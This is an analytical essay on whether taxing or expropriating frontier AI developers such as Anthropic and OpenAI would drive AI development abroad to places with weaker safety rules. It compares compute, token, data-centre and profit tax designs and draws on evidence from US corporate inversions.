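# Does taxing or expropriating AI developers drive development to places with weaker safety rules?

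## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several governments now want to tax these companies but have not settled how. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists 34 options for the United States alone, and *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes lawmakers who cannot yet define what they want to tax. Opponents argue that heavily taxed developers will do their work in another country, and some add that the other country will have weaker safety rules.

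A levy is any compulsory payment that a state demands of a developer, in cash or in shares. Expropriation is when a state takes ownership or control of a company or its assets, with or without compensation. The two can overlap. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would give the public half the shares of leading AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) treats the plan as a tax, while the law professor Ilya Somin regards it as confiscation, arguing in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that seizing half of a business is still seizing property. Safety arbitrage means moving AI development to escape safety rules, or moving it for some other reason and escaping them as a result. The second kind matters most here, because a company that leaves over tax may not have considered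 the safety rules at all.

### What a frontier developer needs

Training a frontier model means running very many specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. That takes industrial-scale electric power, a few thousand specialists, training data, a great deal of capital, and customers whose payments cover the cost. Anthropic's prospectus for its autumn 2026 share listing shows the proportions unusually clearly.

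Computing power is the largest cost. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. By November the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion and ran as far as 2045, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The workforce is small by comparison. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and not all of them were researchers. The company had raised $141 billion in capital, by Mowshowitz's calculation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

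Anthropic owns little of the hardware it depends on. It rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, some of which are also its competitors, investors and customers. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) also reports that some of the power contracts run for twenty years, four times as long as the chip leases. A developer of this kind therefore has few machines to ship abroad, but it has long contracts and would usually still owe payments if it left them early.

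OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is Californian. Most of their strongest foreign rivals, including DeepSeek, are Chinese, and the best-known European developer, Mistral, is based in Paris. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of computing power to American developers, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The essay acknowledges that there are no good figures for each developer's computing by country.

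### The claim and the people who make it

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives the plainest statement of the economic half of the claim. It opposes a compute tax, which is a tax on the computing power that AI uses. Some supporters want the tax because it would slow AI down and give workers and lawmakers time to adjust. ITIF replies that a tax in one country cannot do that, because investment and innovation would move to other countries that build AI. The United States would then lose its lead, while the worldwide pace would hardly change. As evidence, ITIF points to companies already looking abroad for data-centre sites. Brazil and Mexico are the newest favourites, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to host them.

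That evidence is real, but it doesn't show that taxes drive developers abroad. ITIF itself says these companies are reacting to American officials who resist new construction, which is different from a tax. And a developer in San Francisco that uses a data centre in Brazil has not itself moved abroad.

The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar case. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, calls the AI capital a government could tax "too elastic", meaning that it would shrink sharply if taxed, and predicts that AI development "would just shift offshore". Michel is discussing tax rates near 100 per cent, however. Few people would dispute the prediction at that level, and it gives little guidance about a rate of 5 or 10 per cent.

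Neither ITIF nor Michel bases the argument on safety. The safety part has come mostly from disputes over regulation and energy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical study of the arms-race argument in AI policy, quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" unless the country met the industry's energy needs. Anthropic also said that authoritarian regimes were already courting them. It was warning about electricity rather than tax, but it included something ITIF leaves out, a destination whose government does not share the home country's restraint.

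In its strongest form, the claim is that software crosses borders easily, so a developer can serve American customers from almost anywhere. A levy in one country therefore has little effect on demand for AI but a large effect on where developers build it, and work moves to the next-best place. If that place has weaker safety rules, the world ends up with about as much frontier AI as before, under worse supervision, and the country that imposed the levy loses influence over how it is developed. On this view, even someone who wants AI to slow down should oppose the levy.

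### The reply that nobody is going anywhere

Many people who follow the industry think developers' threats to leave are a bluff. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest version of that view. It was written by an advocate from the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying of these threats, "That's just theater, that's just negotiating leverage." It argues that technology companies keep their headquarters in Silicon Valley, Seattle and Manhattan despite the crowding, high costs and high taxes. If they will not move a research building a hundred miles to save billions in rent, they are unlikely to move it across an ocean, and their scarce experts may refuse to bring their families along.

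A reader objected that development can move abroad without any company relocating, because investment can shift gradually as an outside investor such as SoftBank decides where to send its next billions, or as Microsoft picks the site of its next data centre. Another participant accepted this but called it irrelevant. To escape American or Californian regulation, a company would have to stop doing business in that jurisdiction, and it seemed implausible that any of these companies would stop selling to Americans. The first reader replied that American companies might all stay and still lose ground to foreign competitors, and that American cloud companies facing high barriers to training their own models might offer DeepSeek's instead.

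The point about giving up the market is a good one, but it concerns regulation and applies only partly to taxes. A law that binds everyone who sells to Americans still applies to a company that moves abroad, but a developer could avoid a tax on computing done in the United States by training its model in Brazil and selling it in Ohio. The reply therefore doesn't defeat ITIF's argument that a tax would push development abroad, at least for the tax ITIF has in mind. The safety half of the argument is weaker, because if American safety law applies to sales, the developer that trained in Brazil would still have to obey it.

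Another reason to doubt the threats, according to Redwood Research, is that the US government could forbid the move. To escape American leverage, a company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and the president could stop most of that without a vote in Congress, using existing powers over exports and foreign transactions. Redwood Research concludes that threatening to relocate gives companies no bargaining power. This argument is persuasive for a company trying to leave American control entirely, but one avoiding a tax may not need to go nearly that far. In the comments under *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, one reader noted that a developer could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres. Another argued that over two years or more, the location of today's hardware hardly matters compared with where new hardware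 goes.

### Four links

The two camps are often arguing about different steps, which is easier to see once the claim is laid out as a chain.

1. The levy makes some other place more profitable for the developer than home.
2. Something then moves there: the company, its people, its machines, or some other part of it.
3. The place that receives it has weaker safety rules in practice, and not just on paper.
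4. The home state thereby loses its hold over the safety of the work.

Profitability comes down to a comparison. A developer earns more in its present location than it would in the next-best one, because the suppliers, staff, investors and customers are close by; economists call that extra profit a location rent. Over whatever period the company plans for, moving pays only if

levy escaped by moving > location rent given up + cost of the move.

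Anthropic's figures illustrate the size of the left-hand side. If suppliers had passed on all of a 10 per cent compute tax and all the machines had been in the United States, the bill for the second quarter of 2026 would have been $560 million, just under 5 per cent of that quarter's revenue. That could easily tip the choice of site for a new data centre, but it looks small next to the loss of the whole American market. The left-hand side also counts only what the company escapes by moving, so even a large levy adds nothing if the company would still owe it after the move.

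The claim holds only if every link in the chain does. Another country might be more profitable, but export controls or reluctant staff might keep everything at home. The work might move to a country with rules at least as strict, or leave a country that had few binding rules itself. Or it might move somewhere with weaker rules, but the home state might still control it through its power over sales, chips or owners. In each case the levy may still have done economic damage, but it has not made AI development less safe by driving it abroad. If each of the four links has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 24 per cent chance.

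This is a demanding test of the safety claim, and it would be unfair to apply all of it to ITIF or Michel. Their complaint about lost investment requires only that another place is more profitable and that development moves there. The chain also doesn't cover everything that opponents of a levy worry about, since foreign rivals could grow at the expense of taxed American companies even if nobody moved.

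### What exactly would move

"Leaving" is an imprecise term for a company whose parts are already in different places. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its address, and most of its computing runs on other companies' machines. At least six things could move, more or less independently of each other.

| Part | What a move would consist of | Where to look for evidence |
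| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal seat | A new foreign parent company goes on top of the group (an inversion) | Past inversions and the laws that governments passed against them |
| Reported profits | The accounts show the income in a low-tax country while the work stays put (profit shifting) | Company accounts and tax data |
| Owners | Founders and large shareholders change their country of residence | Studies of how wealthy people respond to tax |
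| Researchers | Staff emigrate, or join a laboratory abroad | Studies of migration among inventors and scientists |
| Computing power | Operators build new data centres abroad, or ship chips there | Siting decisions, power supply, export controls |
| Model files | Someone copies a trained model to a foreign server | Security practice and export law |

Evidence that AI developers can move profits abroad is only weak evidence that they can move laboratories, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the first as proof of the second. A company can shift profit to another country through a contract between two subsidiaries, while the same engineers train the same model in the same building under the same law. That gives treasuries reason for concern but has no direct bearing on safety. Moving researchers and computing power together would matter far more for safety, but a company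 can't do that through tax accounting alone.

The claim also depends on how far a company must move to escape the tax. Ramzanali sorts the American tax options by whether local, state or federal government could adopt them. A company can escape a California-only tax on its premises by moving to Nevada, which is relatively easy because it keeps its currency, chip suppliers and investors, and its foreign employees keep their right to work in the country. Even the forum participant who thought nobody would give up American customers allowed that strict Californian rules might at some point start to push companies out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A company that moves to Nevada is still subject to Congress, federal tax and federal export controls. Cases of companies leaving California are therefore evidence of how much a state can tax without driving them out, but only weak evidence of what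 a federal tax would do, since a developer could escape that only by moving something of value out of the country.

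## Which taxes give a developer a reason to leave?

What a developer would have to move to avoid a tax depends on what the government taxes, and opponents of AI taxes often overlook this. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, says in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". The proposals described in the article include a tax on data-centre energy and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A developer could avoid the energy tax by using machines in another country, but it would still owe a token tax on its sales to Americans.

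### How much tax a good location can bear

A company gains nothing by leaving as long as

V_home(1 − t_home) ≥ V_abroad(1 − t_abroad) − M.

Here V is the business's pre-tax value in each place over the company's planning period, t is the share of that value taken in tax, and M is the cost of moving. Suppose the business is worth 130 at home and 100 in the best foreign location, where tax takes 15 per cent, and moving costs 10. Leaving would yield 85 − 10 = 75. Staying yields at least as much unless the home country takes more than 55 of the 130, or about 42 per cent.

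That 55 is the sum of the 15 the company would have paid in foreign tax, the 10 it would have spent on moving, and the location rent of 30. A country with a strong location can therefore charge nearly three times the foreign rate before the company gains by leaving, though this result is sensitive to the inputs.

| Case | Highest home rate before leaving pays |
| --- | --- |
| The example above | 42% |
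| Moving costs nothing | 35% |
| The business is worth only 110 at home | 32% |
| The foreign country charges no tax | 31% |
| A new data centre, worth 105 at home and 100 abroad, with nothing yet to move | 19% |
| No home advantage and no cost of moving | 15% |

These numbers are illustrative. A frontier laboratory's value outside its home country is the hardest to estimate in practice, because there are so few cases to learn from. The new data centre in the table shows that the limit differs between parts of the same company, so a 25 per cent tax could send the next data centre abroad without moving the laboratory.

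American technology companies already pay well below the official federal rate of 21 per cent. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 per cent for Alphabet, 3.6 per cent for Meta, 2.4 per cent for Microsoft and 1.4 per cent for Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. These rates can't be used directly in the condition, because t has to cover later years too, and companies that are investing heavily get large deductions now and pay more later.

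### Why the average rate decides where and the marginal rate decides how much

The t in the condition is the average effective tax rate, which is all the tax a company expects to pay in a place divided by all the profit it expects to make there. Choosing between two countries is all-or-nothing, so the company compares totals. Once it has chosen, it keeps buying chips until the next batch would no longer pay for itself. How much it invests therefore depends on the marginal effective rate, which is the tax rate on an investment that only just breaks even.

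The two rates can be far apart. Full expensing, an American tax rule, lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it. The 2025 tax law made this rule permanent (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, 2026). Suppose a profitable company spends 100 on chips that bring in 110 a year later, and its investors demand a return of 10 per cent. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the deduction saves the company 21, so the chips cost it 79. Tax then takes 21 per cent of the 110 and leaves 86.9, which is 10 per cent more than 79. The marginal rate is zero because the government has in effect paid the same share of the cost as it takes of the proceeds.

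If the chips instead bring in 200, the company still buys them, but the government takes 21 per cent of a large surplus that the company could have kept in a country without a profit tax. A tax that doesn't discourage investment at home can therefore still give a company a reason to locate elsewhere. Borrowing widens the gap between these two effects, because companies also deduct the interest they pay. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes the result as a subsidy for data centres built with debt.

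Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would mainly affect the marginal rate. It would end full expensing for data centres that devote at least 20 per cent of their use to AI, unless they meet a demanding environmental standard. Their owners could still deduct the full cost, but more slowly. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that the bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, when owners would be claiming the delayed deductions. They warn that it could drive AI investment overseas, but their model's estimate of the long-run damage is less than 0.05 per cent of the American economy. That could still be a noticeable loss for the data-centre business, but it does not suggest that investment would leave on a large scale.

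A windfall tax takes a share of profits above a normal return. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. They are right about the marginal rate, but the tax still raises the average rate, and raises it most for the most successful companies. The tax gives a developer no reason to leave if its extra profit depends on being in San Francisco. But if the profit comes from a trained model or an unusually good team, the developer might earn much the same in London or Abu Dhabi, and then the tax is a reason to leave. Gordon and Patel's own doubts are that windfalls are hard to capture under today's tax system and that serious revenue may be years away.

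### Taxes that fall where the work is done

An origin-based tax falls where production takes place, while a destination-based tax falls where the customer is, wherever the seller is located. Ramzanali sorts the 34 American options by who pays rather than by where the tax falls: ten are taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on automation, while five are general tax reforms. The automation taxes fall on employers that replace workers with machines, so a developer would gain little by moving to avoid them. Patel and Gordon argued that broader taxes on capital income would do more good than any tax on AI alone. Patel later wrote a survey of the proposals with Aparna Mathur, Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

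For the question of leaving, the main designs sort as follows.

| Tax | Who pays it | Where it falls | Does moving the laboratory avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre tax, on electricity, equipment or receipts | Data-centre operators, who can pass it on to developers | Where the machines are | No, but using machines abroad does |
| Compute tax on training | The developer or its cloud supplier | Where the training runs | No, but training abroad does |
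| Profit tax, including a windfall tax | The developer | Where the company reports its profit | Partly, and moving profits on paper may be enough |
| Digital services tax | The seller | Where the users are | No |
| Token tax at the point of sale | The seller, who can pass it on to users | Where the users are | No |
| Destination-based cash-flow tax | Sellers and importers | Where the customers are | No |

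A developer can rent computing power abroad without moving, so none of the taxes on machines gives its researchers a reason to leave. A threatened American tax on overseas data centres would limit this option.

The sums vary widely. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A site that drew a full gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million. If Anthropic were the only user of five such sites and its suppliers passed on the whole tax, it would pay roughly 2 per cent more for computing than it did in the second quarter of 2026. A company seems very unlikely to give up a good site with a secure power supply to avoid that increase.

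Senator Ron Wyden's proposal of August 2026 could cost much more. Besides ending full expensing for new data centres, it would tax their operators' gross receipts at a rate in the "low single digits". A tax on receipts is charged before expenses are deducted, so it can take a large share of a thin profit, and even a loss-making operator would owe it. Lautz and colleagues show that a 4 per cent tax on receipts can amount to 40 per cent of a company's net income, or even 200 per cent. An operator that keeps $10 of every $100 it takes in would lose $4 of that $10, and one that keeps $2 would owe twice its profit.

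The 200 per cent rate assumes that the operator absorbs the whole tax, and no operator would stay for long at that rate. But its American competitors would mostly face the same charge, so it could probably raise its prices, making computing about 4 per cent more expensive for its customers. How much it could raise them depends on how easily customers can rent computing abroad, which neither Wyden's proposal nor Warner's would tax. Wyden's would also exempt data centres from before 2024 for all but the largest companies. Smaller operators would therefore pay the tax only on new sites, which they could still choose to build in another country.

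Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, another opponent of restricting data centres, warns in comments that Leddy quotes that if the United States blocks them, the business will pick up overseas. But he also wants to abolish data-centre subsidies, and predicts that companies will build the centres anyway because of American demand. Removing a subsidy affects an investor's return in the same way as adding a tax of the same size. If Lincicome is right about subsidies, American sites can bear at least some extra tax.

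A compute tax is a tax on computation. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht lists hours of chip time, processing power and data-centre electricity as possible tax bases. This is the tax design developers could most easily avoid by relocating, because a training run can take place far from both the researchers and the customers.

The tax also has a problem unrelated to borders. A government could charge it per floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step in a computer. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that argues for token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) consider a developer that finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations. Its tax bill halves, although the output has the same economic value. Gordon and Patel make a similar point about training, where the tax base shrinks as methods improve.

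Profit taxes are partly origin-based, but they depend more on where a company reports its profits than on where it does its work. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to copy older technology companies, which have been especially aggressive in reporting profits in tax havens. They favour making American companies pay tax at home on foreign profits that other governments tax too lightly, an approach the 15 per cent global minimum tax also takes. Shifting profits on paper is usually far cheaper for a developer than moving its operations, so a profit tax gives it a stronger reason to shift profits than to relocate.

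### Taxes that fall where the customers are

Suppose the home country in the earlier example adds a tax on sales to its own residents that costs the company 20, wherever it is based. Staying and leaving now each yield 20 less, so the highest rate the country can set on everything else without giving the company a reason to leave is still 42 per cent. The company has less money and may invest less, but it could avoid the tax only by no longer selling to those residents. Foreign competitors pay the same tax on the same sales, so the tax doesn't put the company at a disadvantage in its home market either.

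Several European countries charge digital services taxes on the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users, even if the companies have no office or profit there. Like all taxes on receipts, these take a high share of profit from companies with thin margins. A revenue tax on AI companies could use the same base. If it instead applied to the worldwide revenue of companies resident in the country, a company could avoid it by changing its residence.

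Irwin and colleagues define a **token tax** as a surcharge on the use of a model, applied at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 per cent, a developer that bills a customer one dollar owes ten cents to the government of the customer's country. The tax would apply only to developers above some revenue threshold, and only to final consumption. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, because a tax on tools that businesses use to make other things would accumulate along the supply chain and discourage investment. The exemption follows the economist Anton Korinek, who, writing with Lee Lockwood, argues for separating final services from productive investment. (Korinek discloses in *Future tax policy* that he holds an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council.)

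Politicians tend to want to tax business use of AI rather than exempt it. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed a token tax that Bloomberg Government reports would cover "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". Representative Greg Casar's bill would tie the rate to the unemployment rate, to tax AI more when it puts people out of work. For someone worried about automation, exempting businesses would leave out the use that the tax is meant to cover.

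Collecting the tax is harder than defining it. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, which run the models on developers' behalf, to act as the tax inspectors, in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the number of tokens that the developer reports with its own records, without looking inside the model. This is a black-box audit.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use for that type of model, with separate rates for different languages. Norway has used such "norm" rates against tax evasion.
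3. If that fails as well, the developer has to open up its process for generating text to outside auditors. This is a white-box audit.

A dishonest developer could cheat in several ways. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so the developer could bill the customer for one count and report a lower one. It could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Reasoning models also produce tokens that neither the user nor the auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues concede that black-box audits and norm rates are still unsolved research problems. That leaves only the white-box audit, which developers will resist most because it exposes their trade secrets.

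Wamhoff and colleagues add that each company defines its own tokens and can change the definition, so Congress would be taxing a measurement that the taxpayers control. This is a serious objection to Steyer's version, which would charge a fraction of a cent per unit, but a weaker objection to taxing a percentage of the bill. Under a percentage tax, a developer that doubles its token count and halves its price per token owes the same amount as before. Governments already know how to tax a percentage of a bill, so much of the elaborate audit might be unnecessary. Flat monthly subscriptions would also be easier to tax this way, because they have no price per token.

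Either version of the token tax would be hard to apply to self-hosted models. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their model files for anyone to download. A company that runs such a model on its own machines buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax and no cloud company to keep records. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but as research topics rather than working tools. Until such tools exist, a substantial token tax would push some heavy users towards models they run themselves. This is a form of leakage, in which activity suppressed in one place reappears in another. The taxed developers could lose business to foreign rivals without anyone relocating.

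A token tax on sales to Greek customers is the same whether the developer is in California or Singapore, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving. Irwin and colleagues therefore concede more than they need to when they discuss the objection that such a tax would make leading developers relocate. The evidence they cite is about how inventors and companies respond to personal and corporate income taxes, which they can escape by moving. A better objection is that the tax would reduce demand for AI, and with it the money available for research.

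The **destination-based cash-flow tax** is a profit tax with the same resistance to relocation. Unlike an ordinary profit tax, it lets companies deduct all their investment at once, which makes the marginal rate zero, as in the chip example. It also has a border adjustment, which means that companies leave export sales out of their taxable income and cannot deduct what they import.

For example, a developer might sell 100 to customers at home and 60 abroad, and spend 90 on staff and computing at home. An ordinary profit tax of 25 per cent applies to 160 − 90 = 70, so the developer pays 17.5. It could escape that tax by moving everything abroad, including its profits. The border-adjusted tax excludes exports, so the developer pays 25 per cent of 100 − 90 = 10, or 2.5. If it then moves abroad, its sales to the home country become imports. Business customers can no longer deduct what they buy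 from it, and it has to register and pay tax on its sales to consumers, as foreign sellers do under many value-added taxes. Either way, the tax on those sales is 25, and nobody can deduct the 90 of costs at home because they are now foreign.

On these figures, leaving would multiply the developer's tax bill by ten. In practice the advantage of staying would be smaller, because economists expect the border adjustment to raise the value of the home currency. That would make home staff and computing more expensive in foreign money, which in theory cancels the benefit of deducting them, so the tax would favour neither place. Economists disagree about how quickly currencies would adjust, and the speed might matter a good deal to a developer partway through a ten-year building programme.

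### What governments have enacted, and the threat of retaliation

The clearest examples of enacted taxes on AI infrastructure are local. AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* reports that Henrico County, Virginia, raised its tax on data-centre computers in 2025 from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value. The tax on equipment assessed at $1 billion therefore rose from $4 million to $26 million. Prince William County, also in Virginia, raised its rate from $2.15 to $3.70, although its tax covers the computers of every business. An operator can avoid either increase by building in the next county, which is even easier than moving from California to Nevada.

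At the federal level, Warner, Salinas and Casar had introduced bills by August 2026, while Wyden had published only a draft. The one recent federal measure to become law is a charge rather than a tax. It makes eligible data centres bear all the transmission costs assigned to them, which raises the cost of an American site much as a small tax would. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it on 3 December.

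No national government appears to have a token or compute tax in force. Many countries already tax AI services through general taxes on sales. About 170 have a value-added tax, according to Bloomberg Government. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would rather extend those taxes to digital services they don't yet cover than create a new tax. The United States has no value-added tax to extend.

Taxes on sales are also vulnerable to foreign political pressure. When European countries introduced digital services taxes, which fell largely on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs against those that refused to withdraw them. Irwin and colleagues expect token taxes to meet the same response. They suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did when it passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition. But this would be harder for the Union to do with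 taxes, because it passed those laws by majority vote, whereas its tax laws generally need the consent of every member state. The United States would have to win over only one member to block a tax.

Retaliation of this kind hurts the taxing country's exporters. It gives the developer no further reason to move, but it can stop a government from passing or keeping the tax. The risk is greatest for countries that import AI. The United States faces less risk because its token tax would fall mainly on American developers, and the US government, which has the strongest record of retaliating on their behalf, would be collecting the money.

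## Do companies change nationality to escape tax, and what moves when they do?

Most of the AI taxes under discussion apply regardless of a developer's nationality. A US profit tax depends partly on nationality, because the United States also taxes a group with an American parent company on part of its foreign earnings. A group can escape the tax on those earnings through an inversion, which makes a foreign company its parent. American companies have used inversions since 1983, so there is a long record of what else moves when a company changes its legal home.

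### How an inversion works

For tax purposes, a company is American if it is incorporated in the United States, wherever its managers work. That once made it very easy for a company to change nationality, a move known as an inversion, and the simplest kind took four steps. The first company known to have inverted, the engineering firm McDermott International, moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama and kept its headquarters in Houston, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017).

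1. The American company set up a subsidiary in a country such as Bermuda.
2. Shareholders exchanged their shares in the American company for shares in the Bermudan one, which became the parent.
3. The group moved its other foreign subsidiaries out from under the American company, so that their profits no longer belonged to an American taxpayer.
4. The new parent lent money to the American company, which deducted the interest from its American profits.

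The United States still taxes what an inverted group earns there, although the loan in the fourth step also reduces that taxable income.

Since 2004 an American company has generally needed to combine with a real foreign business to move its legal home abroad. The Economic Policy Institute describes how Medtronic, a Minnesota maker of medical devices, moved its legal home to Ireland by buying an Irish competitor, Covidien. In such a deal, shareholders exchange their old shares for new ones. The tax authorities treat the exchange as a sale, so shareholders owe capital gains tax on any gain even if they receive no cash, and some long-standing Medtronic shareholders sued over this. The problem would be worse at an AI developer, where founders and early employees hold shares that cost them almost nothing. At the top federal rate of 20 per cent, someone with $10 million of such shares would owe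 about $2 million.

### The barrier in American law

The effect of section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, depends mainly on how much of the new foreign parent the American company's former shareholders own. The partner sizes below are for a developer worth $1 trillion and a merger paid for entirely in shares.

| Former shareholders' stake in the new parent | Value of the foreign partner | Tax treatment |
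| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% or more | Up to $250 billion | The new parent counts as American, so the inversion fails |
| At least 60% but less than 80% | More than $250 billion, up to about $667 billion | The new parent counts as foreign, but the American company faces extra tax for ten years |
| Less than 60% | More than about $667 billion | The new parent counts as foreign |

When the tax authorities calculate these stakes, they ignore shares that the new parent sells in a public offering connected with the deal, so a developer can't get below 80 per cent by bringing in new investors at the same time. It has to find a very large foreign business willing to merge, and the developer's executives would probably have to share control with that company's.

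There is one exception. A group can invert without a large partner if it already has substantial business activities in the new country. The regulations that define this, the IRS's *Substantial Business Activities* (2015), come from the American tax authority and set a threshold of 25 per cent for each of the following:

- the group's employees, counted both by number and by pay;
- its tangible assets;
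- its income from outside customers.

Companies complained that hardly any global business has a quarter of its activity in one foreign country, but the IRS kept all the tests. To meet the employee test, Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, would have to base at least 1,325 of them in the new country. The income test would be even harder to meet, because a developer with customers all over the world is very unlikely to earn a quarter of its income in Ireland or Singapore. In practice, only a country with a large market would do. A company also can't qualify by moving staff or assets mainly to get around section 7874, because these count towards the group's total but not towards the new country's share.

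Exit charges are taxes on property that leaves the country's tax system. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if an inverting company transfers assets to its new foreign parent, the United States taxes the company as if it had sold them. If the American company's former shareholders own between 60 and 80 per cent of the new parent, section 7874 adds a rule that could hurt AI developers in particular. For ten years, the American company's taxable income cannot be lower than its gains from transferring property to foreign affiliates plus its income from licensing property to them.

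Suppose a developer inverts, with its former shareholders owning 70 per cent of the new foreign parent, and its American company then sells its models and code to that parent for $100 billion. If the American company has already deducted what they cost to develop, the whole $100 billion is a gain, and the tax at 21 per cent is $21 billion. Past losses can't reduce that bill, nor can most tax credits. OpenAI and Anthropic have a history of losses, so they would be giving up a real advantage. It would be cheaper to leave the models in the American company.

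### How many companies have gone, and what they saved

The Congressional Budget Office counted 60 inversions between 1983 and 2015, with no more than seven in any year. A 2002 study by Mihir Desai and James Hines, which supplied part of that list, found that large companies with extensive foreign assets and heavy debts were the most likely to invert. That fits the tax incentives, since an inversion saves tax on foreign profits and makes lending within the group more useful.

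The companies' worldwide tax fell from an average of 29 per cent of earnings in the year before the inversion to 18 per cent in the year after, an average saving of $45 million per company. Their American tax fell by more, about $65 million, because some of the profit was now taxable in other countries. The results varied widely, from a saving of $237 million to an increase of $45 million, and seven of the 26 companies ended up paying more tax.

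Those 26 are only half of the inversions completed from 1994 to 2014. The office left out most of the others because the companies had made losses before or after inverting, and today's AI developers most resemble those loss-making companies. A developer without profits has little tax to save, although it might invert now in the hope of saving later. The comparison also has no control group. Tax rates fell at other companies over part of the same period, and an American company that merges with a lightly taxed foreign one will report a lower average rate even if nothing else changes. The 11-point fall therefore probably overstates the effect of inversion itself.

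The office projected that the Treasury would lose $12 billion in 2027, or about 2.5 per cent of corporate tax revenue. That figure combines losses from new inversions with losses from the growth of profit shifting by companies that keep their American parent. It predates the tax reform of December 2017, so it can't be used as a current forecast.

The drug industry is a useful comparison for AI because its value also lies in intellectual property that it can sell worldwide. It produced nine of the 60 inversions, more than any other industry. Yet those nine companies held only about 3 per cent of the industry's assets in 2011, so nearly all of the industry stayed American even though the incentive to leave was unusually strong.

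European evidence also shows that tax affects whether companies move their headquarters. Laamanen, Torstila and Simula (2012) studied 52 cross-border moves of corporate and regional headquarters in Europe between 1996 and 2006. At the average tax rate, one extra percentage point of corporate tax raised the likelihood of a move by 6.8 per cent. Few companies move, so the absolute increase is small. If five in a hundred would have moved anyway, the extra point of tax brings the expected number to about 5.3.

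The economist Johannes Voget studied the extra tax that some countries charged when companies brought foreign profits home. He compared 140 multinationals that moved their headquarters between 1997 and 2007 with 1,943 that did not. An increase of 10 percentage points in that tax would have raised the share that moved by 2.2 points, from about 6.7 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Tax has a much larger effect once a merger is under way. Simmler (2017) compares Voget's result with earlier work by Harry Huizinga and Voget on where the parent company ends up after a cross-border merger. In that earlier study, when the two companies are of equal size, one extra percentage point of tax on repatriated profits makes a country 9 percentage points less likely to get the parent. Simmler suggests that the effect is larger probably because the study considers only companies that were merging anyway and had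 to choose one country or the other, so tax could easily decide the choice. For AI, this suggests that a levy is more likely to influence where a merged developer puts its parent than to make a settled developer move.

### What the rules of 2014 to 2017 changed

In the first nine months of 2014, ten American companies with combined assets of about $300 billion announced that they were considering inversions. In September the Treasury made it harder for inverting companies to pass the ownership tests and to access their untaxed foreign profits. Only four of the ten, including Medtronic, went through with it. The Treasury's action was not the only reason the other six didn't, since bad publicity also played a part and Pfizer's bid for the British company AstraZeneca failed because the two sides couldn't agree.

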